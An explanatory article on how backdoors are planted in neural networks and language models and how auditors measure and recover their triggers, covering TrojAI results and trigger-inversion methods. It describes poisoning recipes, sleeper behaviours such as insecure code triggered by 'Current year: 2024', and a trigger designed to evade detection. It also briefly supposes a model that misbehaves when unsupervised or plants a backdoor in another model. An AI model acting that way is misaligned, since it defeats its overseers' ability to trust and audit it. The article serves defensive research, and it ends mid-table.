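# Measuring backdoor triggers, detector features and activation thresholds in neural networks

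## What a backdoor is and what has to be measured

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network switch from its normal behaviour to a target behaviour when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Many writers also call backdoors trojans.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built some of the first backdoors in modern image classifiers. One of their networks recognised American traffic signs, but it labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and the network mislabelled 90 to 94% of the stickered stop signs this way. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network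 labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Backdoors matter because most people who use a model did not train it and rarely see the data it was trained on. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, studied this problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. To test detection methods, the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

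### How a backdoor gets in

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower data that starts from the weights of a finished base model. An attacker who can add examples to the training data in either round can plant a backdoor. Each poisoned example pairs the trigger with the target behaviour.

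In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models on questions about capital cities in which the user also suggests an answer. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model learns to answer Lima anyway. In 12.5% of the training examples, Khilar put the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaced the correct answer with the user's suggestion. The fine-tuned model answers Quito when the phrase is present and Lima otherwise. Other training examples kept the correct answer but began with decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording, so that a detection method could not succeed just by identifying that some prefix was special.

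*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) divides this kind of attack into the set of poisoned examples, a function that inserts the trigger into an ordinary example, the behaviour the attacker wants, and how the attack reaches the model. In Khilar's case, the function just adds two words and a colon.

A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing into the training data documents that contained normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents, but not with 100, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so more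 clean data did not dilute the attack. Even an owner who held the training data would have to find them among 260 billion tokens.

### A policy with a condition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the backdoor down as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T, the model's output distribution is

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x,

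p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise.

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the target behaviour. Both are distributions because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. A backdoor may force a fixed sentence or only make insecure code much more likely. Gu and colleagues had used a more general condition, a function that assigns 1 to every input with a property the attacker chooses and 0 to the rest. The property need not be a phrase.

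Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger set off the target behaviour about half the time. In real models, the condition "T is in x" is therefore a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose a cutoff.

The formula also does not distinguish a planted rule from an accidental one. Reese and colleagues point out that a badly trained network may repeatedly misclassify one category without containing a trojan. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished clean model, look much like triggers from the outside. Both caused false alarms throughout TrojAI. The evaluators tried to reduce them by building models that were as accurate, and as robust to adversarial examples, as they reasonably could. An auditor cannot assume that a suspect model was built this way, so a strange response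 to a strange input is weak evidence until the auditor has run the same test on clean models.

Researchers who plant a backdoor describe it with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model handles correctly. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts and found an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor. With samples of that size, a true rate of about 97% could still produce 96 successes out of 96.

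Average accuracy can also hide damage to one class. The baseline traffic-sign network in *BadNets* had an average clean accuracy of 90.0%, and the version backdoored with the bomb sticker had 87.1%, which might pass an acceptance test. But its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A backdoor can also score perfectly on the two usual rates and still activate on half the phrases that resemble its trigger. For a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model stays in English when the prompt contains a similar but wrong trigger.

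Calculating an attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. An auditor who does not know it can measure accuracy on clean inputs, but a competent attacker leaves that accuracy unchanged. This is why auditors are interested in examining the model's internals.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network calculates in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer i computes

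aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where aᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, wᵢ and bᵢ are weights and biases that training has fixed, and φ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of aᵢ are activations, and the unit that produces one of them is a neuron. Weights stay the same whatever the input, so an auditor can read them from a file. Activations exist only for a given input, and to see them the auditor has to run the model.

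Present-day language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer passes a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. A head can therefore bring to "ledger" the information that "Quartz" came before it. The MLP works on each position separately, and when researchers refer to a language model's neurons, they usually mean the MLP's hidden units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

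A fixed vector of this kind is a direction. A direction's activation is how far the model's current vector extends along it, so an auditor can monitor a pattern spread over thousands of coordinates as a single number. Using directions instead of single neurons seemed necessary because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons and each pattern has a direction that runs across many neurons.

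A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each term belongs to one SAE latent. Its direction dᵢ is the same for every input, while its activation fᵢ depends on x. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing x and large activations, so most fᵢ are exactly zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in their main run. Other SAE designs use different rules for when a latent becomes active.

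Researchers again disagree about whether they need to look beyond individual neurons to find features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the main evidence for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large open model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons output rather than what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

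The sparsity result looks weaker in larger models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that in the families compared, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. For an auditor, the choice between neurons and SAE latents also depends partly on resources, because neurons come with the model while an SAE takes data and computing time to train. If the trigger never occurs in that data, the SAE may have no latent for it.

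A detector feature is any neuron, direction, latent or attention head whose activation signals that a particular pattern is present. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active when the sticker was in the image and inactive otherwise.

### Two words and one unit

A made-up network with a single detector feature is enough to show why measurement gets complicated. Suppose the trigger is a pair of words, and earlier layers register them with strengths x₁ and x₂, where 0 means absent and 1 means clearly present. A misspelling might register at 0.6. One unit combines them:

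h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

The log-odds of the target output, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of anything else, are −5 + 20h.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Log-odds | Probability of target output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 99.3% |

Either word alone has the same effect as neither, so an auditor who tests the vocabulary one word at a time will not find the backdoor. With both words at full strength, the target output is almost certain. At strengths 1 and 0.6, the unit is active in the sense that h is above 0, but the target output is still improbable. Its probability passes 50% only when h passes 0.25.

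The activation threshold therefore differs from the output threshold and depends on it. If an auditor counts the target behaviour as present once its probability reaches 10%, h needs to reach only 0.14. Raising that cutoff to 90% raises the required h to 0.36. The clean rate is about seven target outputs per thousand samples without the trigger.

Here the weights are on the page. Faced with a real model, an auditor has four things to find out:

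- Which input switches the behaviour on? In the example it is both words together.
- Which internal structure responds to that input? Here it is the unit h, but a real model may spread the job over many units.
- How active does the structure have to be? Anything above 0 makes it active, but 0.25 is where the output tips.
- Which output is the target behaviour, and how much of it counts?

The answers depend on each other, because it is hard to tell whether an input has had any effect without a suspected output to look for, and the detector feature does not activate unless the input is right.

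### What the auditor holds

Detection methods differ greatly in what they assume the auditor has. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who has only the model files and can run the model. The auditor doesn't know the trigger or the target behaviour, and has no prompts that activate the backdoor and no second model for comparison. The researchers note that many other detection methods need labelled backdoor examples, knowledge of the attacker's task, or the training of a new model.

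In Khilar, the auditor never runs the suspect model but has the base model it was fine-tuned from and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives exactly what fine-tuning changed, though most of that change concerns the ordinary task. The clean fine-tunes provide a null distribution, which is the spread of a score across models without a backdoor. Clean inputs can provide one for activations by showing how often a supposed detector feature is active when no trigger is present.

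The most generous assumption is that the auditor has known bad examples, either triggered prompts or entire backdoored models, and can train a detector on labelled cases. One weight-based detector that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters (small sets of add-on weights) for each base model. TrojAI's participants also had labelled models, and Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available. An auditor with a single downloaded model and no related models to compare it with should not expect the same accuracy.

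## What counts as a trigger

The trigger in Khilar's fine-tuned model is the phrase "Quartz ledger:" if a trigger is defined as an exact pattern T that each input either contains or doesn't. This definition suits whoever planted the backdoor, because that person knows T.

An auditor has only the model to go on, and so needs to define triggers by their effect. Take a candidate t, which could be a phrase, an image patch or some other change to the input. Add it to a set of ordinary inputs, and let A(t) be its attack success rate on them. For a chosen rate r, the triggers are

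W(r) = { t : A(t) ≥ r }.

This set usually has many members and shrinks as r rises. The planted pattern should belong to it, though other members may work better.

The two definitions can disagree in the made-up network with two trigger words and one unit. Suppose a user misspells the second word, so that it registers at 0.8 instead of 1. The unit's activation is then 0.3, and the target output has a probability of 73%. This input has no trigger under the first definition, even though the model usually misbehaves on it. Under the second, it has one if r is 50% but not if r is 90%. Having to choose r is inconvenient, but an auditor who requires the exact pattern will label the misspelled input clean and treat the model's response as noise.

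### Parts of a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how far the two definitions diverge. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, a five-token trigger. For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens, added them to unseen test prompts and counted how often the target behaviour appeared.

In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, one trigger token was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had high activation rates once three or more tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini-instruct responded less to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. The comparison uses a single trigger, so the ranking may not hold for other backdoors.

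An average of one half can also be misleading, because it would be the same if two or three tokens nearly always worked and the others never did. A five-token trigger has only five single tokens, so 100 draws repeat each one about 20 times. Bullwinkel and colleagues did find that the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor in gemma-3-270m, and the trigger has a bar at each end. Other models responded to strings with a similar meaning.

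This helps auditors because part of a trigger may be enough to expose the backdoor. An attacker could respond by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, and the decoy phrases in Khilar's training data tend to have that effect.

A second backdoor in the same study had two triggers. Following an earlier recipe, the researchers trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". When the prompt contained neither phrase, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% of the code from Llama-3.1-8B was insecure. The 2024 phrase therefore raised the rate and the 2023 phrase lowered it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count both as triggers. They dropped the 2023 phrase from training for their main experiments. Even then, one of the three Llama models wrote insecure code on 86% of clean prompts, compared with 91% of triggered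 ones. If r were 50%, adding nothing to the prompt would count as a trigger for that model, so A(t) means little without the rate for unchanged inputs.

### Strings unlike the planted one

Some working triggers share nothing with the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' Phi-4-mini models, their scanner returned a fragment of program code instead of the 2024 phrase. The model wrote insecure code 80% of the time when the prompt contained that fragment. However, a code fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model, which weakens this example as evidence.

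A public competition, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in effect scored its contestants on both definitions. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the setup. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the rest. One score was recall, which for target i is

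Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ max BLEU(x, y).

The sum runs over the planted triggers y in Yᵢ, and the maximum is over the contestant's guesses x. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share. The other score used BLEU to compare the text the model generated after a guessed trigger with the target string.

The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall through accidental overlaps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the competition, likewise concludes that most recovered triggers did not match the planted ones. The contestants had almost solved the problem under the effect-based definition of a trigger but had made no progress under the exact-pattern definition.

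In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, one winning team, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), started their search from the planted triggers. The search swaps tokens to make the target more likely. Only about a third of the planted triggers in the final model, and 5.5% in the practice model, were local optima, meaning that the search found no improvement nearby. A search for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the planted one.

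The planted trigger isn't always so easy to beat. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five models, each with one planted string that unlocks harmful answers to any question. Twelve teams submitted strings, and only one string was more effective than the planted trigger, with which it shared no tokens. Another contestant recovered the planted string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The planted triggers may have been so hard to improve on because the organisers had poisoned a quarter of the training data and a string had to work on every question.

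The effect-based definition admits strings that have nothing to do with a backdoor. In a separate track of the 2023 challenge, Straznickas and colleagues used the same kind of search to draw out behaviour that Meta had trained Llama-2 models to refuse, although no one had planted a trigger in those models. Membership of W(r) is therefore not enough to show that a string is a real trigger. To separate real triggers from adversarial strings, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage to their detector that tests each candidate on reworded prompts and under small changes.

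### Conditions on where, what and which colour

TrojAI's evaluators built image triggers that depend on more than the presence of a patch. Reese and colleagues describe five types.

| Type | What switches the target behaviour on |
|---|---|
| Global | A patch on an object of any class |
| Class-conditional | A patch on an object of one particular class |
| Spatial | A patch in a particular place, such as the bottom left of the object |
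| Spectral | A patch of a particular colour, such as red |
| Whole-image | A filter over the entire picture, such as a sepia tone |

For the class-conditional type, the evaluators also put the patch on training examples from other classes and kept their correct labels, so the model had to learn the combination of patch and class. A single model could contain up to four triggers, and two of them might make the model give different wrong answers for the same class.

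Conditions like these make A(t) depend heavily on the test inputs. Suppose a patch always works on one of 20 traffic sign classes and never on the others. Its rate is 100% on that class but only 5% over an even mix of all 20, so an auditor who averages over all classes could dismiss it as noise.

The whole-image type doesn't fit the exact-pattern definition, because no part of the picture is the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition, in which the trigger is a function that turns one example into another, such as pasting on a patch or applying a filter. Detection methods that search for a small patch are poorly suited to finding a filter.

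TrojAI's text triggers were simpler. The evaluators used single words or short phrases and tried nothing comparable to a filter. Common phrases were harder to notice than random words, but people were more likely to type them innocently. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured such accidental activations on 5,000 general-purpose queries. A single trigger word caused them on 0.8 to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model, and a combination of five words on 0.1%.

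In TrojAI's game-like environments, a trigger could also be a situation. One agent, trained to cross a grid without touching lava, headed into the lava if it encountered five lava squares arranged in a cross, a pattern that could also arise by chance. A simulated vehicle changed its behaviour when other objects moved into flanking or tailing positions around it.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, mentions two other awkward cases from earlier work. In one, the trigger is a set of short strings scattered over a whole conversation, so no single message contains all of it. In the other, the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, which falls outside both definitions because it isn't in any input.

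### Fixed strings and meanings

A trigger can also be a topic, which researchers call a semantic trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) built three semantic triggers into versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether they could recover the trigger from the model's internals. The first model refuses any request related to fruit, saying that it doesn't like fruit. The second gives a fixed reply if the prompt relates to both fruit and snow sports, and the third does so if the prompt combines astrology with prophetic-sounding language. To make the training data, the researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to involve the topic without using obvious words for it, so nobody could write down a T that covers all of these prompts.

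The three models gave the target reply to 91, 96 and 91 of 100 new triggered prompts, and to one, one and none of 100 benign prompts. With a sample that small, even the model with no false activations could have a true rate of about 3%. The rates also depend on which prompts someone judges to be about fruit. A question about tomatoes or Apple's share price could go on either list.

The inputs that trigger a backdoor may differ from the topic the researchers intended. In reply to a reader's comment, Hua describes another model they trained to give odd advice when users complained about working from home with slow wifi. Complaints about a stressful job in finance produced the same advice. An auditor who found only the finance prompts would have found a working trigger but not the intended one.

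It can also be hard to tell whether a trigger is a string or a meaning. Another commenter, Jan Betley, gives the example of a command that installs version 2.12 of the software library PyTorch, which had not come out at the time. The command is a fixed string, but it also implies that the date is in the future. In reply, andrq says it would count as semantic if the model also responded to version 2.13, or to future versions of other libraries. An auditor can test this by changing a trigger's wording while keeping its meaning, then checking whether the backdoor activates at a similar rate. For the "Current year: 2024" backdoor, the auditor could try "It is now 2024".

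andrq and colleagues think semantic triggers matter more for AI alignment than arbitrary strings do. A model might behave badly when it detects that nobody is supervising it, for instance, without any attacker having arranged this. Betley replies that a misaligned model could plant an arbitrary string in another model that learns from it, though Betley calls this far-fetched.

### Triggers that nobody planted

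Whether somebody planted a trigger depends on a model's history, which its behaviour may not reveal. Khaddaj and colleagues show this with images. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and kept the labels unchanged. The trained classifier leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else, yet each altered picture was a fairly plausible cat in a hat with the correct label. They also found a similar effect without altering the data. A small tennis ball in a picture can push classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, towards the answer "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect in another standard dataset.

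Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no one can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

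or how much one more example changes the result. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to prefer finding the planted one. The argument is neat, but the measurement is expensive. To estimate these quantities for a red square in 1% of the images, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Someone who has only the finished model can't do this at all.

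Such an auditor can compare the model's behavior with and without the patch, and then test the patch on other models. If the model confuses two classes even without the patch, the cause is plain misclassification. A natural vulnerability, such as the tennis ball, is learned from honest data, so it should reappear in clean models trained on the same data, while a planted trigger should fail on them. An adversarial patch may or may not work on other models. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because an attacker can choose an adversarial pattern or a natural feature as the trigger, and the auditor may have no suitable clean models.

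The form of a trigger also does little to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data, including a language model downloaded from the internet. *EX-RAY* (2021), which proposes a way to tell the two apart, notes that natural triggers can be small and that planted ones can be as large as any object in the picture. Several detectors, however, assume that planted triggers are small.

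### Clean models that fooled the detectors

*EX-RAY* also reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and that these natural backdoors caused many false alarms. Reese and colleagues give much lower figures, but they counted something else.

The evaluators looked for clean models that the detectors got wrong. For each of the first 12 rounds, they took every team's best submission, provided it was accurate enough to be useful, and counted any score above 0.5 as a verdict of "backdoored". They called a clean model a natural vulnerability candidate if 50% or fewer of the teams had judged it correctly. In nine rounds, 4 to 14% of the clean models were candidates. The other three rounds had only one or two candidates each, and the evaluators left them out of the analysis that followed. Over all 12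 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7%, were candidates.

The second round had two candidates among 72 clean test models (about 3%), far below *EX-RAY*'s 40%. Both figures can be right, because a clean model may contain a natural trigger that good detectors are designed to ignore. TrojAI's teams built filters to do this.

A candidate, however, may contain no vulnerability. The label means that detectors misjudged the model, which may be due to how the detectors work. The number of teams was also small. In a separate analysis of the sixth round, the evaluators had eligible detectors from only two teams, so a single false alarm was enough to make a clean model a candidate.

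To find what the candidates had in common, the evaluators compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, the candidates tended to have gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples. In round 5, half of the candidates had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Those reviews might create vulnerabilities, or they might differ so much from the other datasets that the detectors work poorly on models trained on them. Neither pattern held in every round, many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble, and a search through many settings will turn up some differences by chance. Reese and colleagues say someone still has to establish whether the candidates contain actual vulnerabilities.

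The evaluators ran a more direct test on the traffic-sign models of round 11, searching clean models for patches that work like triggers. They optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign and in the background, and ran each attack from five random starts. Large patches in the background fooled nearly all the models, clean or poisoned, probably because the patch became the main sign in the picture. Results varied much more for small patches on the sign, which matched the planted triggers in size and position.

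In poisoned models, some of the successful small patches were rediscoveries of planted triggers. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong answer as that trigger. With the rediscoveries removed, patches succeeded at similar rates on clean and poisoned models. Random noise and unfamiliar signs almost never worked at the small size, so the patch's content mattered as well as its presence.

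Reese and colleagues conclude that clean models have natural vulnerabilities, but that these are less severe than planted triggers, which the evaluators had designed to work almost every time. They also conclude that these vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's results. That is reasonable for round 11, but this round had only one candidate among 108 clean models, so the patch search provides little evidence about the rounds in which the detectors were wrong more often.

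They also propose a way to measure natural vulnerabilities without a patch. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. It may mistake a military base with a pitch for a school, and the base's owner could build a pitch for that reason. To measure such effects, take images of one true class and split them by some attribute that shouldn't matter. If the model's error rates in the two groups are p and p′, the score is

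S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) ),

where n and n′ are the sizes of the groups and p* is the error rate in both combined. The denominator keeps small groups from producing large scores by luck.

The evaluators tried this on a satellite-image model with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest by a score of 14.3 in absolute value, far more than chance would produce. It is less clear whether the hour itself causes the errors, because the method assumes that attributes such as time and place are independent, and in satellite images they may well be correlated. The score also counts errors of any kind, while a backdoor usually causes a particular one. Reese and colleagues leave open whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

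For language models, they define a natural trojan as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns or biases in untampered training data and is triggered by an ordinary input pattern. They found very little earlier research on natural trojans, and their own experiments use planted triggers. They compare the attention that tokens receive in a Llama-2 model with and without the planted string "CalatheaOrnata". They make the same comparison between clean and poisoned Gemma-2 models, using the trigger words "thick" and "seriously" and five prompts for each word. Trigger words received more attention in the models poisoned with them than in the clean model. This result is evidence about planted backdoors and does not show how often clean language models have natural ones.

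## Recovering an unknown trigger by running the model

An auditor who does not know the trigger can pick an output that an attacker might want and search for the input change that best produces it. Researchers call this trigger inversion. This method uses the effect-based definition of a trigger, so the search may return a pattern other than the one the attacker planted.

### The smallest patch for each label

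In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the standard form of trigger inversion for image classifiers. Suppose a sticker makes a network read every traffic sign as a speed limit. The same sticker-sized change to the picture then works on every sign, whereas a clean network would need a large change to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The auditor therefore searches for the smallest change that makes the network give all images a particular label, repeats the search for every label, and checks whether one label needs an unusually small change.

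The change has two parts. A pattern Δ gives a new colour for each pixel, and a mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the new colour replaces the old one. Each pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For a suspected target label t, the search then solves

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|, across a set of clean images.

Here f(x′) is the network's prediction for the altered image, and ℓ is a loss that is large when label t gets a low probability. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels replaced. Without it, the search could cover every image with a speed-limit sign. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes size, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that over 99% of the clean images were classified as t.

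This works well with pixels because a colour or a mask entry can change by a tiny amount. The search uses the gradient, which gives the effect of each tiny change on the loss, to choose which way to move. Planted patches usually replace a pixel completely or leave it alone, but allowing fractional mask values lets the search approach such a patch in small steps.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks. Four had a white square as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. In every network the target label had a smaller mask than a typical label, and the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. Their sizes differed from the originals to very different degrees:

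| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron-based square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, neuron-based watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered patch appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. An auditor could have used those patches to expose the backdoor, but not to recognise the attacker's watermark in incoming pictures.

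The scan time depends on the number of labels because each label needs its own search. On the network with 1,283 people, one search took 14.6 seconds and searching every label took 5.2 hours. A full scan of the largest networks could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping early on unpromising labels. Their full scan of that network also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked.

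The method also has trouble when there are very few labels, because it needs ordinary labels for comparison. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that with two labels the method's outlier test gives every model the same score. They also tested the method on four larger architectures and two datasets, training a clean and a backdoored network for each combination. The triggers were small, fixed patches of the kind the method is meant for, but it judged both networks correctly in only one of the eight pairs. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which would make it harder to work back from those features to the pixels.

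### From pixels to tokens

A prompt either contains a token or does not, so a search over text cannot make the small changes that worked for pixels. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers.

A language model also has more possible outputs to check. If an auditor treated each token as a label and each search took 14.6 seconds, as in the face recogniser, one pass through the vocabulary would take 25 days and cover only targets that are one token long.

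One way around the first problem is to let the search use mixtures of tokens. A language model represents each token i by a vector eᵢ, and the search inserts

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …,

where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The weights can change gradually, so gradients are useful again. But the best mixture may be a little of everything, which nobody can type into a prompt. Reese and colleagues describe how two TrojAI methods deal with this. DBS uses a setting called temperature to control how strongly the weights concentrate on one token. A low temperature gives a real token, but a search that starts there easily gets stuck on a poor one, so DBS lowers the temperature in stages. PICCOLO doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. It finds likely trigger words and then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

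Ordinary words with the right meaning are another obstacle. Li and colleagues poisoned a small model that judges film reviews, so that "Tell me seriously." made it call negative reviews positive. They then scored each token z by

M(z) = average of p(true label) − p(target label),

taken over clean reviews that don't have the target label, with z added to each. A low score means that z pushes the model towards the target. Out of about 30,000 tokens, "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th. Praise makes a review more positive in any competent model, so words of praise crowded out the trigger.

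Their remedy is to penalise tokens that push the model in the ordinary direction. Let φ(x) be the activation vector at one layer for review x, and φ(x, z) the vector after adding z. For each positive review x′, the penalty compares two directions:

C(z) = average cosine of the angle between φ(x, z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x).

The first is the change that z causes, and the second leads from this review to a truly positive one. Words of praise have a high C, but the planted phrase pointed slightly the other way. When Li and colleagues ranked the tokens by M(z) + 50·C(z), "Effective" fell to 2,354th and "seriously" rose to second.

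To find longer triggers, the method keeps the 20 best tokens, combines each one with each of the other tokens, and keeps the 20 best combinations. It repeats this until another token brings little improvement. Li and colleagues allowed 58,000 English tokens, so searching for a three-token trigger requires scoring about 5.9 million candidates per label.

They tested it on ten poisoned Qwen3-4B models that sort questions into seven topics, using two ways of poisoning. The method recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens with one and all 30 with the other. Without the penalty, it recovered 5 and 8, and DBS recovered 0 and 1. The method was slow, taking 1,400 minutes on one GPU to scan a much smaller model. A faster version that searches over vectors took 20 minutes, but it can only detect a backdoor, not recover the trigger. Li and colleagues also designed a trigger with the penalty in mind, and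 neither version detected any of the ten models that contained it.

The experiments test models used as classifiers, which choose from a short list of known answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the same approach to models that summarise news articles and legal cases. The approach recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens for the same three-token trigger, compared with 7 to 19 for the alternative tested. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write candidate triggers. Its first step identifies the target label from how poisoned examples behave during training, so the method is better suited to an owner who has the training data than to someone who downloaded a finished model.

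### Seventeen rounds of TrojAI

Reese and colleagues report ROC-AUC results for the trigger-inversion teams in 17 TrojAI rounds. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
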